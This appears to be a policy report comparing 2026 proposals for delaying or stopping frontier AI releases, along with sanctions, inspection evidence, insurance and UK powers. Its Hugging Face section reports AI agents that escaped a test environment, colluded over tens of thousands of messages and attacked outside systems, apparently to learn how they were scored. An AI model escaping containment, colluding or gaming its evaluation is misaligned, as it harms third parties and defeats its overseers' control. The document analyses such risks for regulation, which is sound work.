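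American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must generally wait 30 days, and the authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. If they do nothing, the merger can proceed. An AI law could likewise let evaluators extend their deadline once, if they give written reasons, and pause it while a developer withholds access.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers release a model without waiting for an evaluation. It requires the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed independent verifier. The verifier must report at least every six months and can lose its licence if it fails to.

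### How the 2026 proposals compare

Of the four proposals below, only the FRONTIER Act has a published text. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describe its terms. Anthropic has shown its own draft to members of Congress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* and a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describe that draft. The California column draws on CalMatters and the governor's announcement in Random Lengths News.

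| | FRONTIER Act (House) | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft (Senate) | Anthropic's draft | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for this column | Bill text | Press reports only | Press reports and a law firm's summary | Press report and official announcement |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal government; details under negotiation | Federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
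| Level of risk | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unsafe models; the talks concern catastrophic risks | Near-term risk of the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain a dangerous system |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | No published text | Whatever the judge requires; press accounts give no standard | No standard in the announcement |
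| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No published text | No period in press accounts | No period in the announcement |
| Review | Departmental hearing; court review of a final order | Challenge in federal court | A judge decides from the start | No procedure in the announcement |
| Late evaluator | Release can go ahead | No published text | No rule in press accounts | No rule in the announcement |
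| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Unpublished draft | Early private draft | Recommendations to legislators |

The Senate draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In the test case, the developer would then have to explain why it was reasonable to release the model four weeks before the repair was ready. The senators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

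The FRONTIER Act is with the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. No hearing appears to have taken place. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

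Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Frank Pallone is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Cruz hopes the two parties will find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). But President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and he can veto a bill.

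In California, governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to create "real shutdown authority". The power in the recommendations would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It would suit an agent that is already attacking other people's computers better than it would suit the test case, an unreleased model that is working as its developer intended.

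### The test case before a judge

Suppose Anthropic's draft were law. If CAISI found the weak safeguards, the Commerce Department would know at once. If a registered outside evaluator identified an imminent risk instead, it would have to tell CAISI and the department within 72 hours. The department's lawyers might then need a week to collect test records and expert statements, and could be in court by day 10.

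That leaves 18 days before the release. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within days and hold a fuller hearing soon afterwards, so a willing judge could decide in time. The press accounts do not specify which procedure Anthropic's draft would use. If the court was slow, the developer could release the model before the ruling, unless the law imposed a standstill as soon as the department filed its case. A four-week standstill would last until day 38, giving the court ten more days and delaying an innocent developer by ten days at most.

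The evidence would be a bigger problem. CAISI found that the safeguards are inadequate, but the department would have to prove that an attack using the model could soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer's experts would say that skilled attackers already have similar tools, as Anthropic and many security executives said in June. A judge who could not tell which side was right would probably refuse the order, because the party seeking one normally has to prove its case. The model would then go on sale on day 28 with its weak safeguards.

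### The same case before the Commerce Secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would take effect as soon as the Secretary served it. The bill requires notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. With four weeks left, the Secretary would find it hard to justify skipping that step and serving the order on the first day. Suppose the developer gets a little over a week to respond and the Secretary serves the order on day 10.

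The provisional order would end by day 55. The fix needs eight weeks, so it would be ready on day 56 if the engineers started immediately, or day 66 if they waited for the order. Either way, the Secretary would need to follow the provisional order with a final one. There would be enough time to do so, because if the developer asked for a hearing within its 10-day limit, the department would have to decide by day 50.

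This design can delay a release, but nobody outside the department has to agree that the delay is justified. No court could review the provisional order on ordinary grounds, such as a lack of evidence. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision. A developer could lose four weeks of sales to a mistaken or politically motivated order and then get no court ruling because the order had expired.

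The power also depends on the Secretary's willingness to use it. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so a Secretary who opposed regulation could ignore CAISI's finding. An independent regulator like the one the British Commons committee wants would be less exposed to this problem.

Combining the two designs would avoid some of these failures. An official could postpone the release date by up to 14 days on a preliminary finding, and a judge would have to approve any longer delay. The official would not have to win a technical dispute before the release date, and the developer would get an independent decision within weeks. The judge would still need a clearer standard than "catastrophic".

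### Permission before release

Under all four proposals, a developer can release a model unless somebody intervenes. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead require developers of advanced models to get authorisation from a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute them, and its approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" altogether, broadly defined as AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. It is still in committee.

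A weaker form of permission requires developers only to take part in testing, whatever the result. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. This would give the government access to models, but not the power to reject one that performed badly.

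China has the main permission regime now in force. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial and national officials review the filing and may test the model themselves. The process is formally a filing rather than a licence application, but companies generally wait for acceptance before they launch. A company that builds a service on an accepted model can usually use a simpler registration process.

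China's technical requirements from February 2024 show how precise such a standard can be. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sampled questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, officials had accepted 302 services.

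In the test case, a Chinese developer could not launch on day 28 without this acceptance, and nobody would need to prove that an attack was imminent. But the published tests focus mainly on content, such as political statements, discrimination and infringements of people's rights. A 95 per cent refusal rate is also poor protection against a determined hacker. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a hacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

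The Chinese regime also gives officials control over what chatbots tell people about politics. An American licensing law could cover only dangerous abilities, but developers would probably still challenge it as a restriction on speech. Such a law would also need better tests than those that missed the Fable 5 bypass.

### What a mistaken delay would cost

A stop order can keep a useful product from people who would never misuse it. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks need it to repair their own systems before attackers find the same flaws. Customers may also move to a competitor whose model is no safer but has not been through the same test.

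The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against mistaken orders. In a hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The developer can ask for the order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. But only final orders have to be published, so the public might never see the reasons for a provisional one. The section on emergency orders also provides no compensation for the developer if an order turns out to have been a mistake.

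The Secretary could also issue a narrower order that restricts the model to certain users or uses, or blocks only versions that lack specified safeguards. In the test case, the developer could release the model on day 28 with its cyber abilities switched off for ordinary customers and give vetted security teams full access. If the restriction worked, this would do much less harm than a complete ban.

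### Weak tests

An order to delay or stop a release based on a test is only as reliable as that test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Evaluators may miss an ability because they do not find the right way to draw it out. They may also raise a false alarm because a model does well in an exercise that is easier than a real attack.

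Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary has published testing methods that bear on the case, officials must apply them before making the finding for a final order. If no such methods exist, the Secretary can make the finding without any technical assessment. This creates the wrong incentive, because publishing methods adds to the Secretary's obligations. The law could instead require the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date and a second team to repeat any test that leads to a long delay.

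Uncertainty about whether a safeguard works is an argument for short, limited orders while evaluators gather more evidence. It does not justify letting every release proceed, because an inconclusive test has not shown that the safeguard works.

### Rules that the regulated companies help to write

The News International notes that Anthropic would have to obey the law it has drafted, and that the thresholds are high. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes the company calling its proposals "sensible policies". They include mandatory testing and routine access for independent evaluators, so the company is not simply trying to escape regulation. The damage thresholds also match those California had already put into law.

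The draft's clause on other authorities protects Anthropic most directly. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and only from a judge, so officials could not repeat what they did to the company in June. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar clause that binds even the president. That clause covers actions that officials take because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who cited foreign espionage instead might still be able to use export controls.

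The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would put the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then override state law. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules. The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on disclosure, incident reporting and outside assessment, including a requirement for approval before release. It does not expressly mention emergency shutdowns, so California might still be able to create a power to order them. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, notes that the Act generally preserves states' authority over how people deploy and use AI.

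In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards, and asked Congress to leave states free to go further. Government standards would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it, because officials depend on the companies for much of the technical knowledge. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers would have to prove their independence to get a licence, but the bill protects them from nearly all claims over a catastrophe, so it would be hard to sue them for a careless report.

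### When is a danger imminent?

If "imminent" means that a particular attack is about to happen, an authority could never meet the test in time to stop a release, because no outsider can be planning an attack that depends on an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act may avoid this problem through its definitions. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to mass harm. Read literally, these definitions require the risk to exist or be about to exist, but the harm can be further away, so the planned release of a dangerous model would meet the test. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and require officials to show that the harm itself was close. Anthropic's draft seems closer to this stricter reading, since Baker Botts describes its test as a foreseeable,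 near-term risk.

An order can also come too late if the law requires a very large harm first. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by leading AI companies has caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A model that helped criminals steal $5 million from each of 300 businesses would cause $1.5 billion in losses, but each theft might count as a separate incident. If so, officials could not act under either proposal, even if the thefts formed a clear pattern.

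A drafter could set different tests for delays of different lengths. A credible finding of serious harm might justify a two-week delay, while a delay of several months would require evidence of a catastrophe. The law could also require officials to consider whether the authority could still act after release. If it could, they could wait for better evidence.

### Harm before release: the Hugging Face breach

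An order that stops only a release cannot prevent harm during training or testing. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

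The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. The report would therefore have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

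The bill lets the Secretary suspend development and internal use, so an order could have stopped further tests after the report. Officials would still have had to show a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the breach itself did far less harm than that. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have needed better containment and monitoring before the test began. The coalition's letter to the Senate therefore asks for evaluations before models are deployed internally. California's experts also want developers to prove that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

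Internal deployment also complicates the test case. If an order delays the release by four weeks, the developer's staff may still use the model in the meantime, perhaps to write software or help train its successor. The order could cover internal use too, but engineers need to run the model to repair its safeguards. A sensible order would allow the repair work under strict isolation and restrict all other internal use.

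### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so to limit the damage, the FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so someone who downloaded the parameters and modified them independently would be free to continue.

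An order issued before publication would be more useful. It could forbid the developer to publish the parameters but allow customers to use the model through the developer's website. The developer could publish the parameters later if the evidence improved.

A delay may help little if the developer still plans to publish the model's parameters once the eight-week fix is ready. People who have the parameters can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often for a small fraction of the original training cost. Testers would therefore have to examine the model without its safeguards, as a capable attacker would use it. If the model was too dangerous without them, a four-week delay would only postpone the harm, and the authority would need the power to prohibit publication for much longer.

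## Setting penalties that affect a release decision

Economists use a simple formula to work out whether a penalty is large enough to make a company obey an order. A company that weighs only money will comply when

p × S > G

where p is the probability of a sanction, S is its size and G is the gain from not complying.

### The calculation for a large developer

Suppose the developer in the test case has an annual turnover of $40 billion and would lose $50 million in profit by releasing the model four weeks late. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so even a developer that was certain to pay it would be $49 million better off releasing on time. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, which is $1.2 billion for this company. The developer should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of that fine is above about 4 per cent ($50 million divided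 by $1.2 billion).

A company pays a fine only if the authority learns of the breach, decides to act, proves its case and wins any appeal. If each of these four steps had a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance would be about 6 per cent, which is enough to deter the developer. At 40 per cent each, it would be under 3 per cent, and the developer would release the model. The result also depends on the other assumptions.

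| Assumption | Gain from early release | Fine | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $50 million | $1.2 billion | About 4% |
| The fine comes three years later, and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year | $50 million | Worth $900 million today | About 6% |
| The fine is a tenth of the maximum | $50 million | $120 million | About 42% |
| The fine is the same share of the maximum as Ofcom's fines on a pornography provider in September 2026 | $50 million | About $49 million | Even a certain fine is too small |
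| Early release wins lasting customers | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | About 83% |

Legislators can make a sanction more likely, as well as larger, by penalizing developers who defy an order not to release a model. Defiance is easier to prove than inadequate safeguards, because the authority has to show only that the order was valid and that the developer released the model anyway. Proving that safeguards were inadequate requires expert evidence, which the developer will dispute. A law that reserves its largest penalty for defiance therefore deters more than one that applies the same maximum only to weak safeguards.

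Strict liability, which makes a company responsible whether or not it was careless, has a similar effect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a strict liability offence for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm to society, comparing them to chemical companies that pollute rivers. It also notes the objection that researchers are already trying to make these systems safe. A penalty cannot produce a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, but it can give a developer a reason to delay release until the safeguard exists.

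### What the calculation leaves out

Authorities seldom impose the maximum penalty. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators struggle to justify severe penalties for isolated failures, because no system of rules can prevent every failure. Their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance will only have to fix the fault. A developer with a clean record could therefore expect a mild response to its first breach, even if that breach was the release of its most dangerous model.

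The gain from early release may also be much larger than a few weeks' profit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers the race for market share a bigger problem than companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause. Trout does not think the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, because they seem to believe that whoever wins the race will shape humanity's future. This is an intuition about two people, but it is a good reason to doubt that any fine would deter a company that thought so much was at stake.

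Competition can also make enforcement easier if the same rule binds every competitor. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) describes how voluntary commitments slow cautious companies while less scrupulous ones skip the tests. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that Ayobami examined let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached or came close to a dangerous level of ability without adequate protection. A regulator that held the rival to the same standard would remove that reason for lowering safeguards, and each company would lose less by delaying a release. This would not help against rivals outside the regulator's reach.

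A developer also has to deal with the same officials over its next model, so if it defies them once, it can expect more demands for documents and closer testing. But a regulator that needs the developer's engineers to explain the next model may hesitate to punish the company over the current one.

Finally, a company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages it owes. Suppose a four-week delay would cost a developer $50 million and make a cyberattack that would do $20 billion of damage one percentage point less likely. The delay would prevent an expected $200 million of damage, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would wait. A start-up with assets of $3 billion would avoid an expected loss of only $30 million by waiting, so it would release the model.

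Trout uses $20 billion as a benchmark because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout thinks Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much, but many start-ups could not. Trout's financial figures are from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Anthropic is now worth many times as much, so inability to pay is mainly a problem with smaller developers and with damage far above $20 billion.

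### What different sanctions change

| Sanction | What it changes for the developer | Main weakness in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | Adds a known cost to early release | A large company can treat it as a business expense |
| Turnover-based fine | Makes the cost grow with the company | It may come years later and be far below the maximum |
| Daily penalty | Makes each further day of sales more expensive | It cannot bring back an open-weight model |
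| Personal liability | Puts managers' own money, careers or freedom at risk | The managers may be in another country |
| Order to delete a model or data | Destroys the product and much of the money spent on it | It is excessive if an eight-week fix would work |
| Loss of market access | Ends sales in one country or region | A small market gives the regulator little influence |
| Public censure | Tells staff, customers and investors about the breach | They may not care |
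| Civil liability, with insurance | Makes the developer or its insurer pay for harm | Victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used |

A daily penalty suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can stop the penalty by withdrawing the model. A gain of $50 million over 28 days is about $1.8 million a day, so a higher daily penalty would make every extra day unprofitable. The $1,000 a day that New York and Illinois charge for a missing disclosure statement would total only $28,000 over the 28 days. EU law on very large online platforms allows up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which for this developer would be about $5.5 million a day and would pass $50 million in total on the tenth day.

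Personal liability puts part of the risk of an early release on a manager, while the company keeps the profit. In British financial firms, senior managers must follow conduct rules, and the FCA can penalise those who break them. A similar law for AI could require each developer to name the executive responsible for a release. In the test case, that person would have to approve the launch knowing about the institute's adverse finding. If the law allowed prison sentences, the company could pay the executive a bonus for taking the risk but could not take the punishment itself. Such a law might also encourage managers to avoid putting warnings in writing, or companies to give the job to somebody with little real power.

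Deletion orders are most useful when a company has built a model improperly. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A fine would have let the company keep the benefit of its misconduct. The developer in the test case has not trained its model unlawfully, and its safeguards need only eight weeks of work. Deletion would make more sense as a last resort for a model that nobody could make safe.

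The effect of a market ban depends on the size of the market and the number of products banned. Suppose Britain accounts for 3 per cent of the developer's sales and of its gain from early release. Keeping only the new model out of Britain for four weeks would cost the company about $1.5 million. Excluding all its products for the same period would cost it about $90 million in revenue, but would also cut off every British business that relied on them. The developer would know that ministers might be reluctant to carry out that threat.

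A very large penalty might also lead the developer to leave the country. In this example, a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would equal a year's British revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit. A compulsory minimum raises that spending, but a strict one can slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. The model covers frequent, less serious errors and excludes catastrophes, so it cannot show how large a fine the test case would justify.

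According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), penalties can also encourage companies to look for loopholes. Complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to avoid its requirements. The Act's heaviest fines, up to 7 per cent of turnover for prohibited uses of AI, give them a reason to do this without breaching its wording. If a duty is vague, a large penalty may therefore lead companies to improve their legal arguments rather than their safeguards.

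### Do inspections make companies safer?

Some of the best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent) and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent (8.3 to 51.3 per cent). The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

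The researchers measured injuries through insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better accident records, which can make injuries seem to increase. But they did not have the list from which California had randomly drawn the firms it inspected, so they chose a comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and size. A US Department of Labor review therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, even though the inspections were random.

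A larger study with a properly randomised comparison group at first found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces entered in a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors did not visit about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited some that were not chosen, which probably made the effect look smaller. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. Inspections therefore seem to help, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

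Johnson and his colleagues also calculated that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. Targeting matters to OSHA because it covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). An AI regulator overseeing a handful of frontier developers could inspect all of them, so a developer would be unlikely to escape notice.

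The 9 per cent figure does not carry over to frontier developers. The Californian firms averaged 34 employees, and Levine (2012) told Congress that an inspection might work partly by informing a firm or making it more aware of hazards. The developer in the test case already has the institute's finding and has decided to release the model anyway. Levine also said that the study did not measure how the threat of inspection affected other firms, which matters most for deterrence. Nobody could run a similar experiment on frontier developers, because there are too few of them and catastrophes are too rare.

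### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces with penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were likely to be similar in other ways, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the area broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Violations at similar companies within about three miles fell by 73 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

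Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. He explained in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) that the estimate relies on several assumptions, including how many inspections normally take place nearby. Even if the true number is much lower, a press release takes far fewer resources than the inspections would.

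Employers improved safety after a press release where unions were strong, but not where unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helped workers to demand changes.

AI researchers can put pressure on their employers without a union because they are scarce and can easily move to a competitor. In November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he soon returned. But those employees were supporting the company's leader, and staff who own shares might also support an early release. Leading developers already receive constant press coverage, so one more critical report might affect them less than it would a factory in a small town. Publishing test results is still worthwhile because it costs little.

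### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied late pick-ups by parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3 at the time) for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

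Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. After the centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, the average was almost 19. At the other four centres, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the 20 weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents worried about some unknown, more serious consequence if they came late too often, and that they learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. They do not claim that all fines work this way, and they expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. The result may also be fragile, because when later researchers described the same situation in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late.

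A frontier developer's lawyers know the maximum penalty before the company decides anything, so it would learn less from a fine than the parents did. The more relevant lesson is the risk of setting a low maximum fine with no stronger sanction beyond it. If a law provides only a $1 million penalty, managers who once worried about an unpredictable government response may come to see early release as something they can pay for. A law can avoid this by adding a power to stop the release, which the developer cannot escape by paying.

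### Graduated enforcement, from advice to shutdown

Most regulators advise a company first, then move on to a warning, a formal order, a fine and eventually a shutdown if it does not respond. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who developed this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), argued that most companies will cooperate with a regulator that starts with persuasion, as long as they know it can impose much harsher sanctions. AISI can only give advice, while the Commerce Department went straight from an informal request to shutting down two models.

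For years, an industry body called NERC ran a voluntary scheme to keep the American electricity grid reliable and secure, but it could not penalise companies, and some did not fully follow its standards. NERC asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress allowed it to penalise companies that broke the standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares this scheme with six other American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. One option it gives for AI would combine plans to correct faults, graduated penalties, public disclosure and suspension of a company's operations.

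They could not tell which regime produced the best security, because too little data was public, but they found that regimes worked less well when the authority lacked staff or expertise. The federal office that enforces health-record privacy lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose substantially. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would need staff who could keep up with each one.

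Critics of graduated enforcement object that it gives uncooperative companies time. If the regulator in the test case spent a week each on advice, a warning, a formal order and a fine, it would not be ready to stop the release until day 28, when the model was due to go on sale. The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that escalating step by step may be unsuitable for potentially catastrophic risks. They also pointed out that some companies respond more to competitors than to the regulator. Others worry that inspectors who spend years persuading a company may become too sympathetic to it.

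Ayobami's proposal would leave less room for negotiation. The law would define levels of risk in advance and attach an action to each. A developer could not release a model that reached a high level unless it could reduce the danger sufficiently. This would save time only if testers could agree on the model's risk level.

A regulator could keep the graduated approach for problems that a company can correct later, such as poor documentation, and start with much tougher sanctions when the harm would be irreversible. For an open-weight model with a serious finding against it, the regulator could begin with a temporary ban on publication. Because there are so few developers, it would know each company's record and could take it into account. Shutting down a developer completely would disrupt so many customers that the company might not believe the threat, so the regulator would also need narrower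 orders, such as switching off a model's cyber abilities.

### Could liability and insurance replace a regulator?

If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would have a reason to delay dangerous releases even without being ordered to. Insurance could strengthen that incentive. An insurer that expects to pay for an accident may inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a company careless because somebody else will pay (moral hazard). Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, concludes that insurers can reduce harm overall if their checks outweigh this effect. Critics cite cases in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

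An insurer covering all $20 billion of possible damage in the example would need to charge about $200 million more in premium for the one-percentage-point increase in risk, so the developer would save money by waiting four weeks. If the policy limit were $1 billion, the same increase would add only about $10 million, and the developer would pay it and release the model.

Most existing policies would not cover such an attack properly. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit the payment for each claim. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it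 alone owned.

A mutual insurer would be easier to organise with only a few very large developers, but harder to finance, because one disaster could cost more than everything its members had paid in. The insurer would have almost no past catastrophes to base premiums on, and would depend on the same uncertain tests as a regulator. Victims would still have to show that a particular model contributed to their losses. If they usually failed, the insurer would expect few claims and have little reason to demand better safeguards.

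In the test case, even a careful insurer could only refuse to cover the release. That refusal would stop the release only if the law barred developers from releasing a model without insurance. A private company would then decide which models could be released, and a developer it refused to cover would want a right of appeal.

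## Who should hold the powers in the United Kingdom

Britain has a respected testing institute, AISI, but no law that makes a developer act on its findings. If Parliament wants to change that, it has to decide who may demand access to a model, who judges the results and who can delay the release. AISI's staff know the most about testing models, but officials at regulators such as Ofcom are used to issuing orders. Most of the companies they would deal with are in the United States or China.

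### Who controls AISI's access

AISI has always depended on developers' goodwill. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were already concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to access unreleased models.

In 2026 AISI also came to depend on the US government. The June export order required a licence before Anthropic could let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As written, the order applied to AISI's British staff, although AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. In September the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold their new models from the institute.

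On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with leading developers "and the US Government". The wording suggests that AISI needed cooperation from both the companies and the US government.

A legal power to demand access would help with a reluctant developer but not with a reluctant US government. If American law forbade a company to share a model with foreigners and British law required it to, the company's managers would risk prison in the US for sharing it and probably a fine in Britain for refusing, so they would almost certainly obey American law. Britain could try to avoid the conflict through an agreement with the US, such as a standing US licence for named AISI staff or joint tests with CAISI, but the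 agreement would last only as long as both governments wanted it to.

### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to be the first British legislation to mention AI agents that escape control. It updates the 2018 rules on the computer systems of essential services such as health, energy and water. It also extends them to data centres and managed IT providers and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

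The Bill originally had no clause on AI agents, but the government tabled one on 19 October 2026, while the Bill was in the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

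Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. The Bill lets regulators designate the most important suppliers to essential services as "critical suppliers". Smith says that if an energy company or data centre used a model, designation could bring both the model and its developer within the Bill's scope.

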